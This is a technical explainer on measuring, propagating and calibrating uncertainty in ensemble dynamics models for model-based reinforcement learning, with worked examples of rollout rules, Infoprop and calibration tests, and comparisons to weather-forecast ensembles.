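| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the total variance | 0.052 | 0.742 |
| Average pairwise divergence | see below | 0.025 | 68.5 |

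The largest member variance ignores the means, so it is identical in the two cases. It can still be useful if the variance output rises on unfamiliar inputs, but training on the likelihood does not ensure this. MOPO, a widely used method for learning policies from fixed datasets, uses this score, while MOReL, a similar method, uses the largest pairwise difference.

The largest pairwise difference tends to grow with the number of members, because a larger group is more likely to contain an extreme prediction. For normally distributed predictions, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.7 with twenty. A threshold chosen for five members would therefore be too strict for twenty. The ensemble standard deviation does not tend to grow this way, but it includes the predicted noise, so it can flag a state that is noisy but well understood.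 Chua and colleagues warn that an exploring agent guided by this combined measure might keep returning to a noisy region where there is nothing left to learn.

Squaring a score keeps the predictions in the same order but changes the relative sizes of their scores. Disagreement is about 52 times as large outside the data as inside, while its square, the variance of the means, is 2,740 times as large. This matters when a method subtracts the score from the reward. The follow-up to the Robotic World Model specified the variance in its paper but computed the standard deviation in its code. Its first author confirmed to Singh that the code was as intended.

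Divergence scores compare the members' whole distributions. One version adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member to the mixture of all of them, but that has no closed formula for Gaussians. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, needed a score that was cheap enough to compute at every step of a rollout, so they compare members in pairs. For each pair, they construct a Gaussian that lies between the two, whose inverse variance is the average of the members' inverse variances. They then average the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the two members to it. If both members have the same variance, the result is

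$$\frac{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

and the score is the average over all pairs. Disagreement thus counts relative to the predicted noise, which is sensible when the variance is right. If the variance has collapsed, the score becomes misleading. With $\sigma$ 22 times too small and the means unchanged, the score inside the data would rise from 0.025 to about 12.

Lu and colleagues describe two further scores that also depend heavily on the predicted variances. The leave-one-out divergence compares one randomly chosen member with a Gaussian that combines the rest. The log-likelihood variance draws a next state from one member, computes its log-probability under every member, and takes the variance of the results. How closely each score follows the real error has to be measured.

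When the state has several dimensions, these scores use vector or matrix norms or sum over the dimensions. Scores based on raw differences need each dimension rescaled in the same way as for the earlier error curves.

### The 2018 comparison of model types

The probabilistic ensemble became a standard dynamics model largely through the work of Chua and colleagues, whose method is called PETS, for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". They tested four kinds of model for planning on simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running with the half-cheetah. The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except the cart and pole. It also ranked first overall, followed by a single network with a variance output, an ensemble without variance outputs, and a single network without a variance output.

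This ranking measures the reward the planner earned, not the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates. A single network with a variance output provides no measure of ensemble disagreement, yet it did slightly better overall than the ensemble without variance outputs, so epistemic uncertainty alone cannot explain the order. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the allowed range. Probabilistic ensembles earned more reward than deterministic models under this noise, and did so more consistently. The type of model also affected reward more than the rule for carrying its uncertainty between rollout steps.

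## Carrying uncertainty forward through a rollout

An ensemble's predictive variance describes one step from a given input. In a rollout, that input is itself a prediction, and the one-step variance leaves out any error already in it. A forecast 50 steps ahead can therefore have a small variance even when the predicted state is far from the true one. Describing the uncertainty of the whole forecast requires carrying each step's uncertainty into the next. There are several rules for doing this, and in the example below, the same five models give final spreads that differ by a factor of about 90 depending on the rule.

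### Four propagation rules

The simplest rule is mean feedback. All members receive the same input, and the average of their predicted means becomes the next shared input. The disagreement at step 50 then measures only how much the members differ about a single step from the shared input at step 49, not how far that input has drifted. Chua and colleagues warn that small biases can compound quickly under this rule, without any indication of the forecast's quality.

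The other rules follow a group of particles, which are copies of the state that all start at the last real observation. Chua and colleagues used 20 particles with five members. In their TS∞ rule (TS stands for trajectory sampling), each particle gets one member at the start and keeps it for the whole rollout. At every step, that member predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian from the particle's current state, and the program draws the next state from it.

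Keeping the member fixed also makes it possible to separate aleatoric from epistemic variance over a whole rollout, not just one step. Particles that share a member differ only through noise, so the average variance within these groups estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance between the groups' averages estimates the epistemic part.

TS1 differs only in that each particle gets a new, randomly chosen member at every step. After a few steps, every particle has passed through a mixture of members, so this way of separating the two kinds of uncertainty no longer works.

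Moment matching also starts by passing particles through the members. It then fits a Gaussian to the mean and variance of all the results and draws a fresh set of particles from it. This loses any structure that a Gaussian cannot represent. Suppose the pole leans 12° to the left in half the particles and 12° to the right in the other half. The fitted Gaussian is centred at 0°, and about a third of the new particles lie within 5° of upright, where there were none before. Chua and colleagues also tried a milder version, distribution sampling, which fits a separate Gaussian to the members' predictions for each particle, so the particles as a group can still form two clusters.

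### Five members over fifty steps

Suppose a system's state is a single number that the true dynamics multiply by a constant at each step. Five ensemble members estimate this constant as 0.96, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04. None of them predicts noise, and the rollout starts from 1.

With mean feedback, the average factor is 1.00, so the predicted state stays at 1. At every step, the members' predictions range from 0.96 to 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.028.

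With TS1, each particle's state is a product of factors, one drawn at random at each step. Each factor has mean 1 and mean square 1.0008, so the variance after $H$ steps is $1.0008^H - 1$. At $H = 50$, the standard deviation is 0.20.

With TS∞, each particle multiplies by the same factor 50 times. The five final states are 0.13, 0.36, 1.00, 2.69 and 7.11, with a mean of 2.26 and a standard deviation of 2.58.

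| Rule | Spread at step 1 | Step 10 | Step 50 | Mean forecast at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean feedback | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 1.00 |
| TS1 | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| TS∞ | 0.028 | 0.29 | 2.58 | 2.26 |

If the true factor is 1.04, the true state at step 50 is 7.11. Under mean feedback, the mean forecast is off by 6.1, about 216 times the reported spread. Under TS1, the error is the same but is about 30 times the spread, and under TS∞ it is 4.8, or 1.9 times the spread. A TS1 particle could reach 7.11 only by drawing the factor 1.04 fifty times in a row, which has a probability of about $10^{-35}$.

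One true value is not enough to show which rule is calibrated. If the true factor were 1.00, mean feedback and TS1 would both forecast perfectly, and TS∞ would be off by 1.26. A fairer check treats each member's factor as equally likely to be the true one. Under TS∞, the interval of one spread around the mean forecast contains the true state in four of the five cases, compared with one of five under each of the other rules. This check assumes that the true factor is one of the members' factors. If it were 1.06 instead, the state would reach 18.4, more than six spreads from the TS∞ forecast.

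Moment matching gives a spread of 0.20 here, the same as TS1. In a linear system, the next step's mean and variance depend only on the current mean and variance, which the fitted Gaussian preserves.

### What each rule leaves out

A short calculation explains the table. Let $d_t$ be a particle's deviation from the average forecast, and $\eta_t$ the amount by which its current member's prediction differs from the average prediction for the same input. For small deviations in one dimension, $d_{t+1} \approx L d_t + \eta_t$, where $L$ is here the local factor by which the average prediction stretches a difference. The variance of the particles then follows

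$$\mathrm{Var}(d_{t+1}) \approx L^2\, \mathrm{Var}(d_t) + 2L\, \mathrm{Cov}(d_t, \eta_t) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta_t)$$

Mean feedback keeps only the last term because all members receive the same input. TS1 keeps the first and last terms, but the covariance is zero because each newly drawn member is independent of the particle's past. TS∞ keeps all three. With $L = 1$, independent deviations grow in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$ and repeated ones in proportion to $H$, which matches the growth of the TS1 and TS∞ spreads between steps 1 and 10 in the table. Later, the TS∞ spread grows even faster because the state grows.

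The covariance is positive when a member's errors have the same sign at successive states, as they do for all five members here. If a member's errors change sign along the path, the covariance can be negative, and TS∞ can then produce a narrower spread than TS1.

*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole functions. Standard methods drew the function's value independently at each step, as if the function changed during the forecast. In one of the paper's examples, each step multiplies the state by 0.95 and adds an unknown offset. If the offset has standard deviation $\sigma$ and stays constant, its contribution to the state eventually has a standard deviation of $\sigma/(1-0.95) = 20\sigma$. Redrawing the offset at every step gives only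 $\sigma/\sqrt{1-0.95^2} \approx 3.2\sigma$. In 20,000 simulated trajectories, treating the unknown constant as noise also produced a much smaller spread.

Their exact remedy draws each new value conditional on all the values already drawn along the same trajectory, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the horizon. An ensemble doesn't need this calculation because each member is already a complete function. Redrawing the function at each step is nearly right for a Gaussian process whose functions vary so rapidly that successive values are almost unrelated, but most physical systems are smoother. For compact latent models, *SJEPA* likewise recommends drawing one transition model per rollout and redrawing only the noise.

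The rule also changes the average forecast (last column of the table). Averaging the members after each step gives 1.00, whereas averaging their finished trajectories gives 2.26. *Learning effective Sargassum transport dynamics from limited drifter observations* (2026) averages finished trajectories to forecast how floating seaweed drifts. Its networks correct an existing model of the motion, and each member produces a full trajectory from the same starting point.

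This difference matters for training policies because it changes the expected reward that training maximises. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the two choices as different objectives. With one draw per episode, the objective is the policy's average reward over several possible systems, each of which stays fixed, while with a draw at every step it is the reward in a single system whose dynamics keep changing. The paper's method draws at every step and averaged 91.2 on 18 standard datasets of simulated robot motion, against 88.2 for the best competing method. It also reweights the ensemble members and limits how far the policy can move from the recorded behaviour, so the result doesn't show that redrawing caused the improvement.

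### The same effect in a trained robot model

Singh measured the effect of mean feedback on a real ensemble, the trained model released with the uncertainty-aware follow-up to the Robotic World Model. The released evaluation code feeds the ensemble mean to all five members through one shared recurrent state. Singh compared this with a version in which each member ran on its own predictions, using 20 non-overlapping trajectories of the four-legged robot.

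A calibrated Gaussian would put 68% of the true values within one predicted standard deviation of the mean. Across the first 100 steps, coverage was 4.6% with mean feedback and 33% with separate rollouts. Separate rollouts also improved two scores that penalise needlessly wide intervals, so the improvement did not come only from wider intervals.

Singh also found that switching from mean feedback to separate rollouts reduced the logarithm of the error-to-spread ratio by about three quarters (interval 0.69 to 0.82). With mean feedback, the average error was 33.4 times the average spread, so this reduction leaves a ratio of about 2.4. A calibrated Gaussian would have a ratio of 0.80.

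On four of the trajectories, the spread under mean feedback rose by a factor of 1.6 between horizons of 1 and 368 steps, while the error rose by a factor of 13. But the error was already 8.3 times the spread at one step, before any error could accumulate, so no propagation rule could have fully corrected the spread.

Singh's own ensembles behaved similarly. On held-out trajectories from all ten episodes, separate rollouts closed 72% of the log gap for members that shared most of their network and 71% for members trained independently. Coverage at 100 steps was still only 42% and 48%, respectively.

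Nobody recorded which episodes the released model trained on, so Singh's test of it may include training data. Singh also tested only the evaluation code. When the follow-up generates simulated experience for policy training, it assigns one member to each simulated robot, and Singh did not measure coverage under that scheme.

A small spread under mean feedback is not necessarily a fault in a reward penalty either. In Singh's reading, the penalty in MOPO is supposed to cover the model's next error at the state the policy has reached, not the error accumulated on the way there. The spread under mean feedback does at least measure how much the members disagree about a single step. It does not measure the uncertainty of the whole forecast, so the follow-up's paper is mistaken when it describes the uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons".

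### When ignorance looks like randomness

A sampled rollout can also spread too widely. Policies trained on simulated experience need transitions that resemble real ones, including the right amount of randomness. TS1 adds each member's predicted noise, but choosing the member at random adds variation that the real system doesn't have.

The five-member example has both faults. The real system is deterministic, so repeated runs from the same start would all end at the same state, and all of the 0.20 spread under TS1 is artificial. Yet 0.20 is also 30 times too small as an estimate of the forecast's error if the true factor is 1.04. A single spread can't measure both the likely error of a forecast and the variation between real runs, because they are different quantities.

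In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) illustrate the excess spread with a random walk. At each step, the state changes by a random action plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained five tiny networks on 1,000 real trajectories of 100 steps, then used them to generate 1,000 more. Under TS1, the generated trajectories spread out much faster than the real ones.

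### How Infoprop works

The paper's remedy, Infoprop, keeps the predicted noise in the simulated states, removes the extra variation caused by disagreement, and records the disagreement separately. It assumes that the real system adds Gaussian noise to a fixed function of the state and action. In one dimension, each step works as follows.

First, Infoprop combines the members into one estimate of the real system's next-state distribution:

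$$\sigma_c^2 = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_c = \sigma_c^2\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Infoprop gives more weight in the mean to ensemble members that predict less noise. Because the members' errors are correlated to an unknown degree, it combines their predictions using covariance intersection, which doesn't reduce the variance as members are added. Treating five members as independent would cut the variance by a factor of five.

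Second, it estimates the epistemic variance from the differences between the members' means and the combined mean:

$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \mu_c)^2$$

Third, it draws a state $\hat s$ exactly as TS1 does, from one randomly chosen member. This sample contains both kinds of variation. Infoprop treats it as a noisy measurement of the state the real system would have reached, and applies the Kalman update, a standard method for estimating a signal from a noisy measurement:

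$$K = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}, \qquad s_{\text{next}} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_c + K(\hat s - \mu_c),\; (1-K)\,\sigma_c^2\big)$$

When the members agree, $K$ is close to 1 and Infoprop leaves the sample almost unchanged. When they disagree strongly, $K$ is close to 0, so Infoprop mostly discards the sample and draws new noise around the combined mean.

If the members predict equal noise, the total variance is $\sigma_c^2$, the estimated noise of the real system, as intended. The sample has variance $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2$, so the shifted mean contributes $K^2(\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2) = K\sigma_c^2$, and the final draw adds the remaining $(1-K)\sigma_c^2$.

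In the two ensemble predictions used earlier to illustrate disagreement, every member predicted a standard deviation of 0.05. $K$ is 0.93 for the prediction inside the training data and 0.005 for the one outside it. For the prediction outside the data, TS1 would spread the next states by 0.74, while Infoprop spreads them by 0.05.

Sampling from the combined distribution directly would give nearly the same states. The reason for the Kalman step is that it also yields a measure of how much the disagreement hides. The remaining variance, $(1-K)\sigma_c^2$, describes how uncertain the real next state still is when the sample $\hat s$ is known. Infoprop converts it to entropy, in bits:

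$$\mathrm H = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\big(2\pi e\,(1-K)\,\sigma_c^2\big) - \log_2 \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the precision to which the state is rounded. The sum of these entropies along a rollout measures the information lost so far about the corresponding real trajectory. In the two cases above, the remaining standard deviation is 0.014 inside the data and 0.050 outside, so a step outside adds about 1.9 bits more to this sum than a step inside. Infoprop uses both the one-step entropy and the running sum to decide when to end a rollout.

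### Assumptions behind Infoprop

The method's two main assumptions are that, wherever it uses the model, the members' predicted variances do not understate the real noise and the predictions have negligible bias on average. The derivation also treats model error as independent of the system's noise and summarises it by its mean and variance. The tested version handles each state dimension separately to save computation.

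The variance assumption matters because the entropy depends on the predicted noise as well as on disagreement. The remaining variance cannot exceed $\sigma_c^2$, however much the members disagree. With the 0.05 noise above, the case outside the data is almost at this limit, so more disagreement would hardly change the score. If the variance outputs have collapsed toward zero, as in the released quadruped model, the limit does too, and the entropy could stay low even when the error is large.

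The five-member example violates the bias assumption when the true factor is 1.04. If each member also predicts the same tiny amount of noise, the combined factor is 1.00 and $K$ is close to 0. The Infoprop rollout then stays near 1, much as it does under mean feedback, while the true state reaches 7.11. The account would record nearly the maximum loss at every step, but the simulated trajectories would be tightly grouped, so a user who looked only at the trajectories would get no warning.

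### Results with Infoprop

In the random walk, Infoprop rollouts closely followed the real distribution. They were slightly more random than the real trajectories and showed no substantial bias. Frauenknecht and colleagues take these results as support for both assumptions in that setting.

They then trained a model on 120,000 steps from the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Over 20 steps without early stopping, Infoprop matched the real distribution of one state dimension much better than TS1. With early stopping, its rollouts remained consistent with the real data for up to 100 steps. MBPO and MACURA, two earlier methods based on TS1, normally limit hopper rollouts at this stage to 11 and 10 steps, respectively. When those methods also ran for 100 steps, MBPO's states spread very widely. MACURA's states were better at first but later became inconsistent with the real data too.

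Policies trained on Infoprop rollouts did as well as or better than MACURA's on four simulated robots, and substantially better than MBPO's. Infoprop's average rollout was also longer on every robot except the four-legged ant. These results support using Infoprop to generate training data. They don't test whether its accumulated uncertainty estimate matches the size of the error, because trajectories that differ step by step can still produce similar distributions of states.

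More realistic data did not always improve learning. On a simulated humanoid, performance became unstable late in training, although the generated states still resembled the real ones. On the hopper, a stricter limit on one-step entropy produced the best data but unstable rewards, while a looser limit led to steadier learning. The researchers suspect that the part of the learner that estimates future reward overfits to such data.

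In their 2026 position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues restate the method with the same formulas and confirm that the trajectory sampling they criticise is TS1. By then, the method had supported the racing experiment on the Mini Wheelbot and work on safe exploration. They leave adapting the method to latent world models for future research.

### Why good control does not settle calibration

In their control experiments, Chua and colleagues found that the propagation rule mattered less than the type of model. They tried mean feedback, moment matching, distribution sampling, TS1 and TS∞, and the more elaborate rules brought only minor improvements. But moment matching, which worked well on the cart and pole, was unreliable on the half-cheetah.

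Their planner used particles to estimate the average reward of each candidate action sequence. It only had to rank the candidates roughly correctly, so an error that affected all of them equally would not change its choice. It also replanned from a real observation at every step, which removed the accumulated state error.

In the five-member example, if the reward is the state itself, mean feedback and TS1 both predict an average reward of 1 at step 50, although their spreads differ by a factor of seven. A planner that uses only the average would therefore score the sequence identically under both rules.

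The spread among particles did help when the planning horizon was too long. As particles separate, the average reward at distant steps depends less on the chosen actions, so those steps have less influence on the plan. Planning with a single predicted trajectory lacks this effect, and it performed poorly on the half-cheetah at long horizons.

The size of the spread matters when a program compares it with a fixed limit. If a rollout in the five-member example must stop when the spread exceeds 0.1, it stops at step 4 under TS∞ and step 13 under TS1, but never stops under mean feedback.

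## Checking whether the reported uncertainty matches the error

A rule that stops a rollout at a fixed spread works only if the spread is roughly the right size. A planner that compares two rollouts only needs the less reliable one to have the larger spread. An alarm for unfamiliar states needs high uncertainty wherever the input is unlike the training data, even if the prediction there is good. Each use needs its own test, and an ensemble can pass one and fail another.

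### Ranking, size and detection

Spearman's rank correlation tests whether uncertainty ranks errors. Sort $n$ predictions by reported uncertainty, sort them again by actual error, and let $d_i$ be the difference between prediction $i$'s two positions. Without ties, the correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if ranking the predictions by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Only the order counts, so multiplying every uncertainty by ten, or squaring it, does not change the correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the raw values follow a straight line, so squaring the uncertainties does change it, and a few huge errors can dominate it.

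Coverage and the error-to-spread ratio test whether the predicted spread is the right size. If a Gaussian prediction is calibrated, about 68% of true values fall within one predicted standard deviation of the mean (one-sigma coverage) and about 95% fall within two. The ratio of average absolute error to average spread is then about 0.80 rather than 1, because the average absolute value of a standard normal draw is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. A higher ratio means the spread is too small.

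The usual measure of detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off the alarm against the share of familiar inputs that do, at every alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC can also measure how well uncertainty detects large errors.

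The following example has six predictions, two of them at unfamiliar inputs, and three possible uncertainty signals.

| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Input | familiar | unfamiliar | familiar | familiar | unfamiliar | familiar |
| Shrunken signal | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Constant signal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
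| Novelty signal | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

| | Rank correlation | One-sigma coverage | Error-to-spread ratio | AUC for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken signal | 1.0 | 0% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Constant signal | undefined | 67% | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Novelty signal | 0 | 17% | 4.8 | 1.0 |

The shrunken signal ranks the errors perfectly, but every true value lies far outside its interval. Although the constant signal is the right size on average, it does not help choose between forecasts. The novelty signal identifies both unfamiliar inputs, but it is useless for ranking errors because the model predicts well at one of them and makes its worst error at a familiar input.

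### Ranking errors when a policy exploits the model

Lu and colleagues tested how well the common ensemble scores rank errors on two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the one-legged hopper. They used standard datasets recorded by policies ranging from random to expert. In one experiment, they trained an ensemble on one policy's data and tested it on the other policies' data.

Their other test more closely resembled training a policy inside a model. They trained policies in the learned model for 500 iterations, from four random seeds, with no penalty for uncertainty. They selected the five policies whose predicted reward most exceeded their real reward and used them to generate trajectories in the model. At each step, they loaded the model's state and the chosen action into the true simulator and recorded the resulting state.

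This test measures the fresh error $\epsilon$ at predicted states. The error recursion requires this quantity, and recorded data can't provide it. The test needs a simulator that can start from any state, so nobody can run it on a physical robot.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score and the squared prediction error.

| Score | Half-cheetah, other policies' data | Half-cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploited model |
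|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest member variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

When the data came from policies that had learned to exploit the model, the three better scores all fell by about 0.2 on the half-cheetah but hardly changed on the hopper. Two robots are too few to show on which systems the scores will fall, but the half-cheetah result means that a good score on other policies' data doesn't guarantee a good score on data from exploiting policies.

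The largest variance predicted by any ensemble member ranked errors nearly as well as the scores that use disagreement, although it ignores the members' means. These simulators are deterministic, so the variance outputs probably reflected the networks' own misfit. The log-likelihood variance and the leave-one-out divergence did much worse. Lu and colleagues think scores that depend on the details of each member's Gaussian are sensitive to how well the network estimated it.

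The number of ensemble members had no consistent effect. The best number depended on the robot, the data and the score, and adding members sometimes raised the rank correlation while lowering the Pearson correlation.

The correlations in the table may not hold for a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty. Such training can steer the policy toward states where the model is wrong but the penalty is low, whereas the policies in this test were not trained to avoid uncertain states.

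### Detecting large errors and distance from the data

Lu and colleagues also found that errors during these rollouts came in spikes. Longer rollouts were more likely to contain a spike, but the one-step error didn't necessarily rise as the rollout moved away from the data. After a spike, the rollout could return to valid states and accurate transitions. These findings are compatible with compounding error, because the gap $e$ to the true trajectory can keep growing while the fresh error $\epsilon$ is small.

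A score that detects spikes in error would be useful even if it ranked ordinary errors poorly. The researchers therefore labelled the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors as events and measured how well each score detected them. Separately, they labelled the state-action pairs farthest from their nearest neighbour in the training data.

The ensemble standard deviation detected the largest 10% of errors with an AUC of 0.90, and the 10% of inputs farthest from the data with an AUC of 0.79. For the top 1%, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.93 and 0.90. The standard deviation was therefore better at finding bad predictions than at finding moderately unfamiliar inputs. This may help a policy that learns inside the model, since unfamiliar transitions that the model predicts correctly are useful training data. But a low standard deviation far from the data can also be wrong, because a network may represent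 very different inputs almost identically.

A detector with an AUC above 0.9 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 70% of the bad steps and also flags 5% of the good ones. About 61% of its alarms are correct if 10% of steps are bad, but only about 12% are correct if 1% of steps are bad. Average precision, which averages the share of correct alarms over thresholds, reflects how rare the bad steps are. For the ensemble standard deviation, it fell from 0.55 for the top 10% of errors to 0.25 for the top 1%, while the AUC rose slightly. Random guessing would score about 0.10 and 0.01, so the standard deviation was informative in both cases, but a program that used it to detect the top 1% of errors and ended a rollout at each alarm would often stop on a false alarm.

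### A robot model with the right order and the wrong size

Singh tested whether the uncertainty reported by the uncertainty-aware follow-up to the Robotic World Model rises with the error, and whether the two match in size. The follow-up's evaluation code feeds the ensemble's mean prediction back to every member. Over the first 100 steps of 20 trajectories, the Spearman correlation between the members' disagreement and the total error was 0.90.

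That figure pools all the steps of each rollout. Later steps tend to have larger errors, so any signal that rises with time, even a step counter, will rank some of the errors correctly. Singh therefore used the step number as a baseline. Disagreement ranked errors better than this baseline at every tested horizon from 8 steps on. It also did so on models that Singh trained and then tested on held-out episodes.

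The size of the model's predicted next movement is a harder baseline to beat, and it also needs no ensemble. On 70 non-overlapping shorter stretches, the correlation at 100 steps was 0.28 higher for disagreement than for this baseline (interval 0.20 to 0.39). At 368 steps, the Spearman correlation was 0.31 higher for disagreement. The Pearson correlation, which Singh had chosen in advance, was 0.14 higher, a difference too small to confirm with 20 trajectories.

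Results on the size tests were much worse. At one step, the mean squared error was 174 times what the spread implied (interval 82 to 255). One-sigma coverage was 16%. Raising it to 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368.

A ratio of 174 in squared error corresponds to a factor of about 13 in the standard deviation, twice the factor of 6.6 that restores coverage. A few very large errors greatly raise the mean squared error, while coverage depends only on whether each error falls inside the interval. The two factors would agree if the errors were Gaussian and the spread were wrong by a constant factor.

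Tuning a reward penalty's weight can compensate for a constant factor, but no single weight can compensate for one that grows from 6.6 to 42. Part of that growth comes from mean feedback.

The uncertainty estimates from Singh's own ensembles were also too low at one step. The ensembles' squared error was 7.6 times what their spread implied when the members shared most of their network, and 2.6 times when Singh trained the members independently. Both figures come from only four held-out trajectories.

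Testing on training data can understate how far a model's spread falls short of its error. For Singh's models, the error-to-spread ratio over 100 steps was 35% lower on training episodes than on held-out ones, though there was no clear difference at one step. The released model may have been trained on the episodes used to test it, so its long-horizon shortfall could be larger on new data than the measured one.

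All of this evidence comes from one dataset of one robot. Singh didn't train a policy, so the tests don't show how much a spread of the wrong size would harm a policy that learns from it.

### Spread and skill in weather forecasting

Weather services have run ensemble forecasts daily since 1992, and their standard test of an ensemble's spread is the spread-skill ratio. This is the spread divided by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean, so a low value means that the spread is too small. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026), which evaluates a faster version of the learned weather model GenCast, explains why a perfect ensemble scores 1. In such an ensemble, the truth behaves like one more member, so the ensemble mean should be as far from the truth, on average, as from a randomly chosen member.

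With few members this needs a correction. If the truth and the $M$ members are independent draws with variance $v$, the ensemble mean has a variance of $v/M$ of its own, and its mean squared error is $v(1 + 1/M)$. The corrected ratio is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}} \times \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean}}$$

The correction is 1% for fifty members and almost 10% for five. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026), a paper on generating forecasts that obey physical constraints, notes that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for calibration. In the six-prediction example, the constant signal has a ratio of 1.01 without the correction.

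Forecasters also use rank histograms. For every forecast, they find the observation's position among the sorted ensemble members and count how often each position occurs. A calibrated ensemble gives a flat histogram. If the ensemble is underdispersive, meaning its spread is too small, the observation often falls below the lowest member or above the highest, and the histogram is U-shaped. An ensemble whose spread is too large is called overdispersive.

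In July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, daily. It predicts up to 15 days ahead by feeding its own forecasts back as inputs. Its members share one network and differ in their starting states and in random noise inside the network. Their spread therefore doesn't measure disagreement between separately trained models, but the same tests apply.

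*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the AI ensemble's forecasts of wind speed ten metres above the ground with observations from 9,246 stations from July to November 2025. With 50 members, the range from the lowest forecast to the highest should contain 49 out of 51 observations, or 96%. The spread of the raw forecasts was much too narrow at short lead times, so the range contained too few observations. This improved at longer lead times as the spread grew. The spread of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was also too narrow, but by less.

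Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report the opposite fault for many quantities higher in the atmosphere, where the same learned ensemble's spread exceeds the error of the ensemble mean. One example in ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* is temperature at about 1.5 kilometres' altitude, which has too much spread between days 2 and 8. Lang and Magnusson suspect the disturbances added to the starting states, which are the same as in the physics-based ensemble. The learned ensemble has smaller errors, so it may need smaller disturbances.

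The choice of reference data probably explains part of the contrast. A station measures the wind at one spot, while the forecast describes a grid cell about 30 kilometres wide. Differences within the cell add to the measured error but not to the ensemble's spread. A user who needs the wind at a particular site still has to allow for them.

Calibration also varies by quantity and lead time in other learned weather ensembles, so a single figure for a whole model would hide these differences. *U-Cast* (2026) reports too little spread at short and medium range for air pressure and surface wind, but a spread similar to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for temperature near the ground and for humidity. In *FourCastNet 3* (2025), the ensemble had too much spread until a lead time of about 24 hours and too little afterward, with its rank histogram gradually flattening.

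### Rescaling the spread

The simplest correction multiplies the spread by a factor chosen to restore coverage on data with known outcomes. Because the quadruped ensemble's shortfall grew with the horizon, Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested the factors on the tenth.

This brought one-sigma coverage to within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Two-sigma coverage over 100 steps was still only 84% instead of 95%, because the errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning that very large errors were more common. Rescaling changes a distribution's width but not its shape. For example, if errors follow a double-exponential distribution, doubling the width of an interval that contains 68% of them raises coverage to only 90%. The robot's errors had even heavier tails than a double-exponential distribution.

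On episodes the model had never seen, Singh found that coverage was close enough to the target in only 72 of 180 combinations of fitted factor, held-out unit and horizon. One-sigma coverage at 100 steps, pooled over all the held-out episodes, was 67%, which is almost exactly right. But the intervals were too wide on some episodes and too narrow on others, so the accurate average doesn't help a user who runs a single rollout.

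Multiplication also leaves the ranking within each horizon as it was, and can't help where the members agree exactly, because zero times any factor is zero. Weather forecasters often use a slightly more flexible correction. Kocsis and Baran fitted a Gaussian, cut off at zero because wind speed can't be negative, with location and scale

$$\mu = a + b^2 \bar f, \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2 S^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the ensemble mean and $S^2$ its variance. The constant $a$ and the factor $b^2$ correct bias, $d^2$ rescales the variance, and $c^2$ adds uncertainty that remains even when all members agree. They refitted the four numbers every day for each station and lead time, using the previous 60 days of forecasts and observations.

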